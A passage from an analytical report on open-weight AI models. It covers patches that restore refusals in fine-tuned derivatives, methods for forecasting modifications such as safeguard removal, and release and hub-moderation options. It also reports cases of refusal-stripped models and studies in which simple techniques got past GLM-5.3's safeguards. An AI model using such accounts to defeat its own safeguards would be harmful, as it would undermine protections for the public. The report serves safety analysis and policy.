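The argument shows only that protecting a few layers, or a few directions of change, isn't enough, because if no weight anywhere in the model changed, no layer's input could change either. Chhabra and colleagues saw something like this in their medical version of Llama 2, where the signal for refusal had weakened at the layer they examined, but almost none of the loss came from that layer's own weights. Peng and colleagues constrain changes to both weights and inputs, and report that their method produced the least harmful models of any they compared, across four base models and several tasks. However, the maintainer has to adopt the method before training starts and needs a collection of harmful requests to protect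 against.

Patches are the most practical option for a model that already exists. Two methods, one by Han and Takahashi and the other by Chhabra and colleagues, locate the internal pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the original assistant, then strengthen it in the derivative with a small change to the weights and no further training. In the Llama family, Han and Takahashi's patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 that the derivatives had lost. Across all four scores, it recovered about 55% of the loss in the Llama family and about 36% in the Qwen family, where the trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones were sharper. Han and Takahashi built and tested the patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, so it may do less well on unfamiliar requests.

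Chhabra and colleagues patched five published models. In the financial version of Gemma 2, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. In the financial version of Llama 2, it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and that model's resistance to several kinds of attack didn't improve. On 1,000 harmless instructions, the patch raised the refusal rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, while five rival methods raised it by 7.5 to 94 points on average. But the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model, which a small firm might not know how to do.

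Han and Takahashi designed their patch so that one version fits every derivative of the same original. In small models, finding the pattern takes a minute or two on a single graphics card. A developer could therefore publish a patch along with its weights, and a clinic or redistributor could apply it to a derivative the developer has never seen. The patch wouldn't stop anyone who wants the refusals gone, because they could leave it out or remove it. Han and Takahashi warn that the information in a published patch could also help someone weaken a model.

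A maintainer will look for a patch only after noticing a problem. None of the 12 community models that Hawkins and colleagues examined came with published safety results, so anyone who downloaded one had to run their own tests to find out whether the original safeguards still worked.

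## Forecasting modifications before a release

A prediction that people will fine-tune a model for medical work is very likely to come true but gives the developer almost no information. A useful forecast specifies a type of modification, a quantity, a date and a probability, such as "There is a 40% chance that by June 1, 2028, at least five accounts outside our company will have published medical fine-tunes of this model on Hugging Face." The forecaster should also set the counting rules in advance. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a borderline case, such as a chatbot tuned on fitness advice, counts as medical.

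Four methods can help make such a forecast: base rates, growth curves, predictions based on related models, and a search for lead users. They provide different information, and only base rates directly give the kind of number required in the example.

### Base rates from earlier releases

To use base rates, a forecaster picks a set of similar earlier models, finds how often people modified them in a given way within a given time, and adjusts for known differences from the new model. Size and family are the obvious criteria for choosing the set.

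The popularity of one model is sometimes a good guide to the popularity of others in its family. In *The ATOM Report*, three Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes had relative adoption scores of 4.1, 6.7 and 8.8 sixty days after release, so any one score would have predicted the others to within a factor of about two. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking mostly stayed close to 1, while Kimi K2.5 reached 9.55 after 90 days, so a forecast for K2.5 based on K2 Thinking would have been too low by almost a factor of ten.

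These comparisons also overestimate how widely new releases will be used, because the reference models all come from lists of the most downloaded models. A developer that expects an average result from such a list is assuming that its model will be a success. The comparison set should include models that hardly anybody used.

Base rates for derivatives are harder to find than base rates for downloads, but some exist. Hugging Face counted 1,966 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B in August 2026, about 16 months after the model's release. The count appears on the page for a quantized (compressed) copy of the model made for hipfire, a program that runs models on AMD graphics cards. Hugging Face lists that copy as a fine-tune, so the count includes more than fine-tunes. Quantized copies can appear quickly. The copy of Qwen3-8B in ggml-org's *Qwen 3*, a collection of models converted for ordinary computers,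 is dated April 28, 2025, the month Qwen3 came out.

A developer might want to adjust these figures for its own release plans. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. A long model card doesn't justify raising a forecast much, because developers probably write better documentation for models they already expect to do well.

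### Growth curves

A growth curve predicts how a total will rise over time. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* borrows one that Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási devised for citations of scientific papers, and uses it for the number of fine-tunes made from a model:

c(t) = m × (exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after release, and the researchers set m to 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The other three parameters differ from model to model:

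- λ, relative fitness, sets the final total, which is e^λ − 1 when m is 1.
- μ, immediacy, sets the timing. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
- σ, longevity, sets how gradually the growth is spread out.

With λ = 7, μ = 2 and σ = 1, a model would have about 32 fine-tunes after 7.4 months, 121 after a year, 474 after two years, and eventually 1,096.

The researchers report that the curve fits most models well, but in their table of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, the fitting failed for ten, including Llama-3.1-8B. All ten came out between July and September 2024, only months before the researchers published, so the curve failed on the newest popular models, for which a forecast would have been most useful.

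Some of the successful fits are also hard to believe. For OpenAI's speech model Whisper-large-v3, λ is about 528,071, which implies a final total with more than 229,000 digits. This can happen when the data cover only the early part of a curve, because many combinations of parameters then fit equally well but give very different forecasts. The equation also gives an implausible result for Qwen1.5-0.5B, although its parameters look reasonable. At t = 12 months, it predicts about 6.4 million fine-tunes, roughly twice the number of models of every kind now on Hugging Face. With t in years, the result would be about 41,000, which is at least possible, so the paper may misstate its units.

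Fitting past data well is a weaker achievement than predicting new data. The paper makes one forecast that can be checked against later records. From 20 days of downloads, the researchers expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release. According to *The ATOM Report*, it had 24.8 million by May 2026, 16 months after release, so the forecast was more than 50 times too high. The two sources may count downloads slightly differently, but that can't plausibly explain such a gap.

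Fitting a growth curve also requires data from after the release. To use one beforehand, a forecaster has to borrow the parameters from earlier models, which makes the curve a more complicated kind of base rate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a similar approach in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*. It uses a few facts known before launch (the organization, the model's size, and whether users must accept terms before downloading) to find similar models, then generates many possible trajectories instead of one curve. It can update these as data arrive.

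The forecasting system was tested on 12 language models during 24 periods when they appeared on Hugging Face's trending list. Given five days of new likes, it predicted those of the next five days with an average error of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. The Bass model, an S-shaped curve based on innovators and imitators, did worst of the five methods, with an error of 0.58. The system's error rose by 13.2% without the data on similar models and by 5.3% without the facts about the model itself.

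That is some support for base rates, but the test was very different from forecasting derivatives before a release. Likes are a poor measure of modification, ten days is a short time, and all 12 models had already become popular enough to trend. The accuracy figures also come from forecasts made with five days of data. With no such data, the system's predictions were appropriately more spread out.

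### Predicting a derivative's performance from its relatives

A developer may also want to know how well a derivative will work. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted this from models' family trees. They used 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

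Their simpler method averages the results of a model's relatives. If two of three relatives answered a question correctly, it gives the model a 67% chance. The more elaborate method represents each model u and each question i by a list of numbers, m_u and x_i, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

ẑ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m_u · x_i))

If a model's numbers are (1, 2) and a question's are (0.5, 0.25), the product is 1 and the chance is 73%. A program adjusts the numbers until the estimates match the known results. It also adds a penalty for every parent and child whose lists of numbers differ, equal to the squared distance between the lists times a fixed weight. A new model with few known results therefore ends up with numbers close to those of its relatives, unless those numbers fit its own answers poorly.

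The researchers measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means the predictions and scores rise and fall together perfectly:

| Method | 18 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B | 200 models from many families |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives plus patterns in the results | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Model type, size and architecture, without ancestry | 0.460 | 0.256 |

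A correlation of 0.719 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in scores. The uncertainty is large because there were only 18 test models. If those models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.89, which includes the 0.460 achieved without using ancestry. The result from 200 models is lower but more trustworthy.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A method that overestimated every model's score by 20 points would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Tamura and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to rank candidates, which suits someone deciding which merge to try. A developer predicting whether a derivative will pass a safety threshold needs the absolute error, which the study doesn't report.

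The most relevant result for safeguards is on instruction following. In the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives on an instruction-following benchmark had a correlation of only 0.175 with the model's actual score, compared with 0.612 on a test of multistep reasoning. Fine-tuning and merging seem to change how a model responds to requests more than some of its reasoning skills. Refusing is also a way of responding to a request, so a model's relatives may not predict its refusals well either, though the study did not test refusals.

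None of this predicts which derivatives people will make. A completely new base model has no derivatives to learn from. The method becomes useful in the weeks after a release, when a developer has tested some derivatives and is choosing which others to test next.

### Searching for lead users

The lead-user method starts with people who are already working around the limits of the previous model. In von Hippel's description, a company team picks an important trend, looks for users who are far ahead on it, and studies what they have built. Ordinary market research tends to miss what users have built. If a customer reports inventing a gadget to make a task easier, the researchers record that customers want an easier task and ignore the gadget.

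The team should also look outside its own market, at fields with a more extreme version of the same need. Antilock brakes, for example, came to cars from aviation, where aircraft need far stronger braking than cars and can't rely on salt or sand on an icy runway. Finding such a field takes some imagination, so von Hippel suggests asking lead users in the target market, who have often already looked elsewhere for help.

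Suppose the trend is toward running larger models on cheaper hardware. A developer could start with people who got its last model to run on old laptops, and ask them who has a harder version of the problem. They might name engineers who need to run a model on a ship with little power and no internet connection. The developer would record how each person solved the problem, what they gave up, and whether the new model makes the solution unnecessary. For example, someone who trained an adapter only because the old model couldn't read long documents has no reason to train another if the new model can read them.

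A model developer could start by checking which modifications attract interest on user forums such as r/LocalLLaMA. Employees of StataCorp, which sells statistical software, do the same with the statistical tests that customers write and post on independent websites. The developer should also talk to redistributors, since Hugging Face reports that people who quantize, adapt and republish models now influence much of what typical users can run. Interviews with people who have worked around refusals would help too, because a security tester and a novelist may have objected to different refusals.

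The best-known evidence for the method comes from 3M. Gary Lilien, von Hippel and three colleagues compared five funded product ideas from lead-user projects with 42 funded ideas that the same divisions had developed by their usual methods. The lead-user ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million in their fifth year, against $18 million for the others. All five lead-user ideas were the basis for major new product lines, compared with one of the 42.

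The weakness is that the sales figures were forecasts by 3M managers rather than actual sales. The researchers reduced them all by 25% because the company's past forecasts had been up to 30% too high. But 41 of the 42 ordinary ideas were improvements to existing products, and sales of a better tape are much easier to forecast than sales of something entirely new, so the right reduction for the lead-user ideas could have been far larger. There were also only five lead-user ideas, and nobody had assigned projects to the two methods at random, although the researchers looked for differences between the teams and found none that mattered. *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method* (Yamashiro and Akimoto, 2016) noted that many researchers had cited the study but none seemed to have reviewed it thoroughly.

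Even if the forecasts were accurate, the study would show only that lead users are a good source of product ideas, not that they help predict what other users will do. For a model developer, interviews are probably most valuable for adding possibilities to the list, such as a use in shipping that the developer couldn't infer from hub records. The developer would still need another way to estimate how likely each possibility is.

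### A worked forecast for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose an established developer plans to release an 8-billion-parameter assistant on June 1, 2027, with a permissive license and ordinary safety training. The developer wants to forecast quantized copies, specialized fine-tunes, merges, and versions with the safeguards removed.

Popularity affects all four, so the forecaster begins with three scenarios. In the first, the new model is as popular as Qwen3-8B, which had about 1,500 fine-tunes after a year if it gained its 1,966 at a steady rate. In the second, the new model is ordinary and gets 300 in its first year, and in the third it is weak and gets 50.

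| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B after about 16 months | 1,966 | Measured |
| New models with refusals deliberately removed, all bases, per month | 338 | Measured, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Chance of a hit, an ordinary release, a weak one | 20%, 50%, 30% | Assumed |
| Fine-tunes in the first year | 1,500, 300, 50 | First extrapolated from Qwen3-8B, others assumed |
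| Quantized copies in the first 30 days | 60, 15, 5 | Assumed |
| Share of fine-tunes for medicine, law or finance | 4% | Assumed |
| Merges for every 20 fine-tunes | 1 | Assumed |
| New model's share of monthly refusal removals | 3%, 1%, 0.2% | Assumed |

The rate for merges, for example, is open to much debate. Of the 143 Qwen2.5-7B models in Tamura and colleagues' sample, 81 were merges and 62 were fine-tunes. But people competing on a leaderboard have a special reason to merge, and Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives across the whole hub. The forecaster therefore assumes a much lower rate than the sample's.

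The next step is to turn expected counts into probabilities. If derivatives appear independently at an average rate of k per period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−k). For versions without safeguards, an ordinary release would expect 1% of 338, or about 3.4, in the first month, which gives a 97% chance of at least one. The chance is almost 100% for a hit and 49% for a weak release. Weighting the three scenarios gives

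0.2 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.83

The same approach, using the Poisson distribution for larger thresholds, produces the other forecasts:

| Published by accounts outside the company | Expected count (hit, ordinary, weak) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 quantized copies by July 1, 2027 | 60, 15, 5 | 87% |
| At least 10 medical, legal or financial fine-tunes by June 1, 2028 | 60, 12, 2 | 58% |
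| At least 20 merges by June 1, 2028 | 75, 15, 2.5 | 26% |
| At least 1 version without safeguards by July 1, 2027 | 10.1, 3.4, 0.7 | 83% |

Most of the inputs are guesses, so the forecaster should check how much the forecasts depend on them. Changing the chances of a hit, an ordinary release and a weak one to 10%, 40% and 50% lowers the forecast for specialized fine-tunes from 58% to 40%. The forecast for a version without safeguards drops less, from 83% to 73%, because it requires only one copy, and even an unpopular model has a fair chance of getting one.

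#### Scoring the forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose everything in the table happens except the merges. The four scores are then 0.017, 0.176, 0.068 and 0.029, which average about 0.072. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

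Zhou and colleagues score forecasts of quantities with pinball loss. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the model will have no more than 1,500 fine-tunes after a year. If it gets 400, the loss is 0.1 × 1,100 = 110. If it gets 2,500, the loss is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Pinball loss penalizes each fine-tune above 1,500 nine times as much as each one short of it, because a forecaster who claims to be 90% sure of a ceiling should rarely see the total exceed it.

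One release isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because the four outcomes all depend on the model's popularity, so forecasts of them tend to be right or wrong together. The developer would need to score forecasts for many releases and compare the results with a simple rule, such as predicting that each new model will have the same outcomes as the previous one. It should also test a sample of the copies that claim to lack safeguards, and save the relevant pages as they appear, since some may be gone by the scoring date.

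### What resists forecasting

**New tools** can make a base rate obsolete within weeks. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed with one newer method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A forecaster who extended the rate that 10a Labs measured before a program automated the work would have expected about 400 new originals over the next four and a half months, but producers published about 1,500. Forecasters could reasonably have expected somebody to automate the process eventually, but predicting when was much harder.

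**Changes to platforms** affect what people do and what a forecaster can count. When a model requires users to accept terms before downloading, the system built by Zhou and colleagues predicts fewer likes and a wider range of outcomes. A hub can also change its recommendations or upload rules. Counting methods can change too. *The ATOM Report* uses download figures with outliers removed up to July 2025 and unfiltered figures from August 2025, so a jump around then could partly reflect the change in method. Some downloads aren't counted, such as those of hipfire's copy of Qwen3-8B, which Hugging Face doesn't track.

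Novel uses have no base rate, because nobody has recorded them before. A forecaster can still estimate how likely a surprise is, such as a 30% chance that one of the ten most-downloaded derivatives after a year will be of a kind missing from the developer's list of expected modifications. After several releases, the developer would know whether its lists are usually too short.

**Private use** is the hardest problem because the forecaster may never learn what users did. A bank that downloads a model once, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own servers adds one download to the public record and no derivatives. For this reason, all four forecasts in the worked example concern published models. A survey could extend the forecasts to private models, but the firms with the most sensitive uses are probably the least likely to reply.

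### Whether anyone has tested the theory

No published study appears to have tested user-innovation theory as a predictor of how people will modify AI models. The closest work describes modifications after the fact or addresses other questions. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) compares discussions around open models with those around ordinary open-source software. It finds that users of open models mostly look for new applications and adapt the models to them, and rarely contribute improvements to the original models. That fits the theory, but the researchers didn't predict which users would make which changes.

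*Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) applies ideas about lead users and toolkits to AI tools that people build for their own work, which aren't derivatives of a model. It cites earlier research on office software, which found that relatively few users did the customizing and that they did it on behalf of their colleagues. Redistributors seem to play a similar role on model hubs, but nobody has used this idea to make a forecast.

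Testing whether lead users improve forecasts wouldn't be very difficult. Before a release, three teams could forecast the same 20 modifications using public records. One team would also interview lead users, chosen with a questionnaire such as the one by Paulus, and another would also interview ordinary users. After a year, the developer would compare the teams' Brier scores, then repeat the test for several more releases. If the team that interviewed lead users did no better than the team that interviewed ordinary users, selecting lead users would have added nothing to the forecasts beyond the value of talking to users in general.

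## What the forecasts imply for release decisions

The decision to release a model depends on how likely someone is to publish a version without safeguards, what people could do with that version, who would gain or suffer, and what the same people could do without it. For the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter assistant, the forecast chance of such a version appearing within a month was 83%. The developer might reasonably release the assistant anyway if the altered version could do little more than write cruel jokes, but if that version could break into hospital networks, even a 20% chance would be too high.

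People who favor release tend to argue that users know about needs that developers don't, that the modifications they publish benefit others, and that withholding a model achieves little because similar ones are available.

### Users know what they need

The economic theory suggests that companies left to themselves support user innovation too little. *The User Innovation Paradigm* (Gambardella, Raasch and von Hippel, 2017) models a market where both users and producers innovate. When few users innovate, a producer gets too few good ideas from them to make up for the cost of supporting them and the sales it loses to people who make their own versions. Support becomes profitable once a large enough share of users innovate, but producers switch later than would be best for society because some of the benefits go to users instead of producers.

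Developers can support users without giving them the weights, though. Hosted fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a model with its own knowledge while the developer keeps control. The usual reply is that hosting doesn't work for some of the users who would gain the most. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending data back to the provider, and that some safety research requires the weights. A developer could give weights only to institutions it has vetted, but it would tend to vet those it has already heard of.

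The argument also says nothing about whether a need is a good one. A fraudster knows what a fraudster needs.

### Harm to people outside the market

Joachim Henkel and von Hippel made the welfare argument in *Welfare Implications of User Innovation* (2005). They concluded that society is probably better off when both users and manufacturers innovate than when only manufacturers do. Users fill niches that are too small for a manufacturer, and what they reveal helps manufacturers learn what people want. Gambardella and colleagues put the benefits in a sum:

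welfare = profits + consumer surplus + tinkering surplus

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay. Tinkering surplus is the net benefit users get from innovating for themselves, including any enjoyment.

Society misses much of the possible gain from users' changes to physical products because few of their designs spread. In national surveys that Gambardella and colleagues cite, only 17% of consumer innovations in Britain, 6.1% in the United States and 5% in Japan spread to companies or other users. Yet 44% of the innovators surveyed in Finland and 66% in Canada were willing to share theirs with anyone for free. A model hub makes sharing much easier, so the welfare argument ought to be stronger for open weights than for kites or surgical tools.

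However, the sum leaves out people who don't make, sell or use the product. Suppose 1,000 modifiers each gain $1,500 from a model and 100,000 other users each gain $50, for a total of $6.5 million. If one derivative also helps criminals steal an extra $10 million from strangers, and we don't count the thieves' gains as a benefit, society is $3.5 million worse off even though the sum is positive.

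Supporters of release can answer that benefits to strangers should count too. A small team that uses a model to fix a flaw in widely used software protects millions of people who have never heard of the model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it.

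That makes the total uncertain, and even a positive total wouldn't settle whether to release the model. A hospital's savings on paperwork don't compensate a woman whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her. Some people will think that no amount of convenience for others justifies that harm, while others will say the law should punish the classmates rather than restrict the model. The second position is more persuasive where the police can identify who made the pictures.

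Gambardella and colleagues also found that policies which make innovating users more productive don't reduce welfare. Applying that result to open weights would require adding third parties to their economic model, because better fine-tuning tools also help people who want to remove safeguards.

### What a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the extra harm people would do because it is available. This may be close to zero if an equally capable open model is already out, even if both models are dangerous. Suppose altered versions of a new model would cause $2 million of extra harm a month until an equivalent appeared. Releasing the model five months before the equivalent would add $10 million of harm, while releasing it one month before would add $2 million. The same model can therefore carry much less marginal risk if it is released a few months later.

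The comparison has to be with something attackers can use. An equally capable closed model isn't a full substitute if its developer monitors requests and bans abusers. AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones because defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before open models catch up.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it, and cost an estimated $46 a run, compared with $85 for the closed model. AISI put open models' lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January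 and September 2025.

The estimate rests on two open models, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The closed models that these open models matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would catch up with those two models as quickly.

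If similar models are already available, a release adds less benefit as well as less harm. A hospital that can already fine-tune a good open model gains little from another one. A developer that counts only the marginal harm of its release should also count only the marginal benefit. To show that benefit, it would have to point to something the existing models lack, such as a better license, a smaller size or a more trusted maker. Saxe makes this kind of argument when he says it would be very risky for American laboratories to abandon the market for frontier open-weight models.

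Developers who judge each release only by the risk it adds can also end up approving a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. If each of twelve releases raises attackers' success rate by 3%, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but the increases compound to 43%. The standard reply, that one developer can't prevent this by abstaining, is true if rivals ignore what it does but weaker if developers copy each other's precautions.

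### Testing the model that users will make

If someone will probably remove a model's refusals, testing those refusals mostly shows how the model will behave for people who don't modify it. A developer should also test the modified versions it forecasts, including quantized copies, ordinary fine-tunes and a version that no longer refuses. For the most dangerous subjects, it should also test a version trained to be better at them, because further training can add abilities beyond those exposed by removing refusals.

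OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the results with closed models and other open ones. The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological capability available from open models, but didn't raise it substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

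OpenAI compared the altered model with o3 to assess how dangerous it is, and with other open models to assess what its release adds. The comparison with open models goes out of date faster. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It tested only two subjects, so the results provide little evidence about fraud or fake sexual images. Its researchers were presumably more skilled than most attackers, but attackers can wait for better methods.

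The US government's tests of GLM-5.2 left this step out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the model on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks without malicious wording that involved building working attacks on a browser component. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

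CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its findings on misuse as a lower bound. The assessment is dated July 8, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so it could inform defenders and later releases but not the decision to publish the model.

Z.ai itself soon showed how much further training could add. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company built GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2's weights in June, though few groups have Z.ai's skill, computing power and large collection of training tasks. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have measured less than half the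 score that Z.ai reached two months later by fine-tuning it.

A worst-case test should state what kind of user it assumes, because a hobbyist with one graphics card, a criminal group with $50,000 and a company with thousands of chips can make very different models from the same weights.

### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that, according to the model card, the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals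 Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, which Z.ai published on August 28. The reporters Baptista and Chen cited critics who said such protections become harder to enforce after release. Z.ai responded that developers of open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

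A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in another Anthropic test the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. It also produced working attacks on known browser flaws in about 12% of attempts, or 50 out of 410, against 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

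Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But other testers also found the model unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's judgment that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On Anthropic's browser test, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, within the lag AISI measured for earlier models.

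There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this weakened the case for a ban. But someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Many casual users lack the hardware to run GLM-5.3. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, which is only enough for a heavily quantized copy, with about 2.3 bits for each of the model's 753 billion parameters.

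Later that month, software makers disclosed a run of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) re-examined his position in response in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he also thought the strain on security teams could be a sign of the system working. The disclosures aren't good evidence against open weights in particular, since researchers reportedly found two of the best-known flaws, both in the programming language PHP, with help from OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

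The two-week delay was probably too short to help defenders much. Partners could look for flaws, but someone then had to write fixes and get them installed. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that program ran for months. A short delay can still be useful for testing, provided the developer is willing to withhold the weights if the results are bad.

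### Comparing the developer's options

A developer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing:

| Option | When it applies | Whom it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Until release | Anyone without a similar model | Blocks useful modifications too |
| Staged access | Before release | People outside the chosen group | Stops working once the weights are public |
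| Data filtering | Before pretraining | People who can't supply the missing knowledge | Can't cover skills with ordinary uses |
| Hosted fine-tuning | While the host offers it | Customers who fail its checks | Customers depend on the host |
| License terms | From release | Companies with something to lose | Anonymous users can ignore them |
| Hub moderation | After someone uploads a model | People who rely on the hub | Other copies survive |

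The best choice depends on the kind of danger. Data filtering works best for rare technical knowledge, but it is a poor fit for cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws. A developer can instead leave specialized hacking practice out of the open version's training. Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended.

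OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and have set no date for ending this requirement. This keeps monitoring in place but favors organizations that can complete registration. A developer could also host its newest model and publish an older one once comparable open models exist. That keeps marginal risk low, but no models would be published if every developer waited for another to go first.

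License terms have more effect on businesses than on hobbyists. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT license, while the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists a custom license. A company with lawyers will probably read the custom license, but derivatives don't always keep their parent's license, so some later users may never see it.

Waiting has a particular value because a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. Suppose a release would bring $5 million in benefits if the modified model turned out to be safe enough, and a $100 million loss if it didn't. A two-month test would reveal which, but would cost $1 million in delayed benefits. If p is the chance of the bad outcome, the expected values in millions of dollars are

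release now: 5(1 − p) − 100p

test first: 4(1 − p)

Testing first is better whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. A real test would sometimes be wrong, which makes waiting less valuable. Waiting is also less valuable if a rival will publish a similar model next week, because the developer would delay the benefits without preventing much of the harm.

### What hubs can do

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. A model without refusals isn't necessarily *designed* for crime, so the policy doesn't clearly cover most of these models.

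In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other people had advertised for attacks also stayed up. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

The developer of a program that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that an altered model simply answers questions, and that this doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he thought distributing the altered models freely to everyone was different.

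Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so a hub could affect many models by changing the rules for a few redistributors. It could require them to keep the original model's warnings, name its parent and run a standard refusal test on every conversion. This would take less work than reviewing every upload, and people could still publish models for fiction or security research.

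It is much harder to remove a model that other accounts have already copied. If there were nine copies and a hub had an independent 90% chance of finding and removing each one, the probability that at least one would survive is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

Even at 99% per copy, it would be about 9%, without counting copies on other sites or private machines.

For some harms, how easily people can find a model matters more than whether any copy survives. Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of classmates may give up if a search doesn't turn up a suitable model, so removing most copies could prevent many cases. A skilled criminal group needs only one copy and will keep looking. Removals by hubs should therefore reduce harm from models that make images of real people more than harm from hacking models.

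If a hub removes models because of words in their titles, uploaders can change the titles. The models would then be harder for criminals to find, but also harder for researchers to count, and ordinary users would be more likely to use them by accident.

### The legal duties of modifiers

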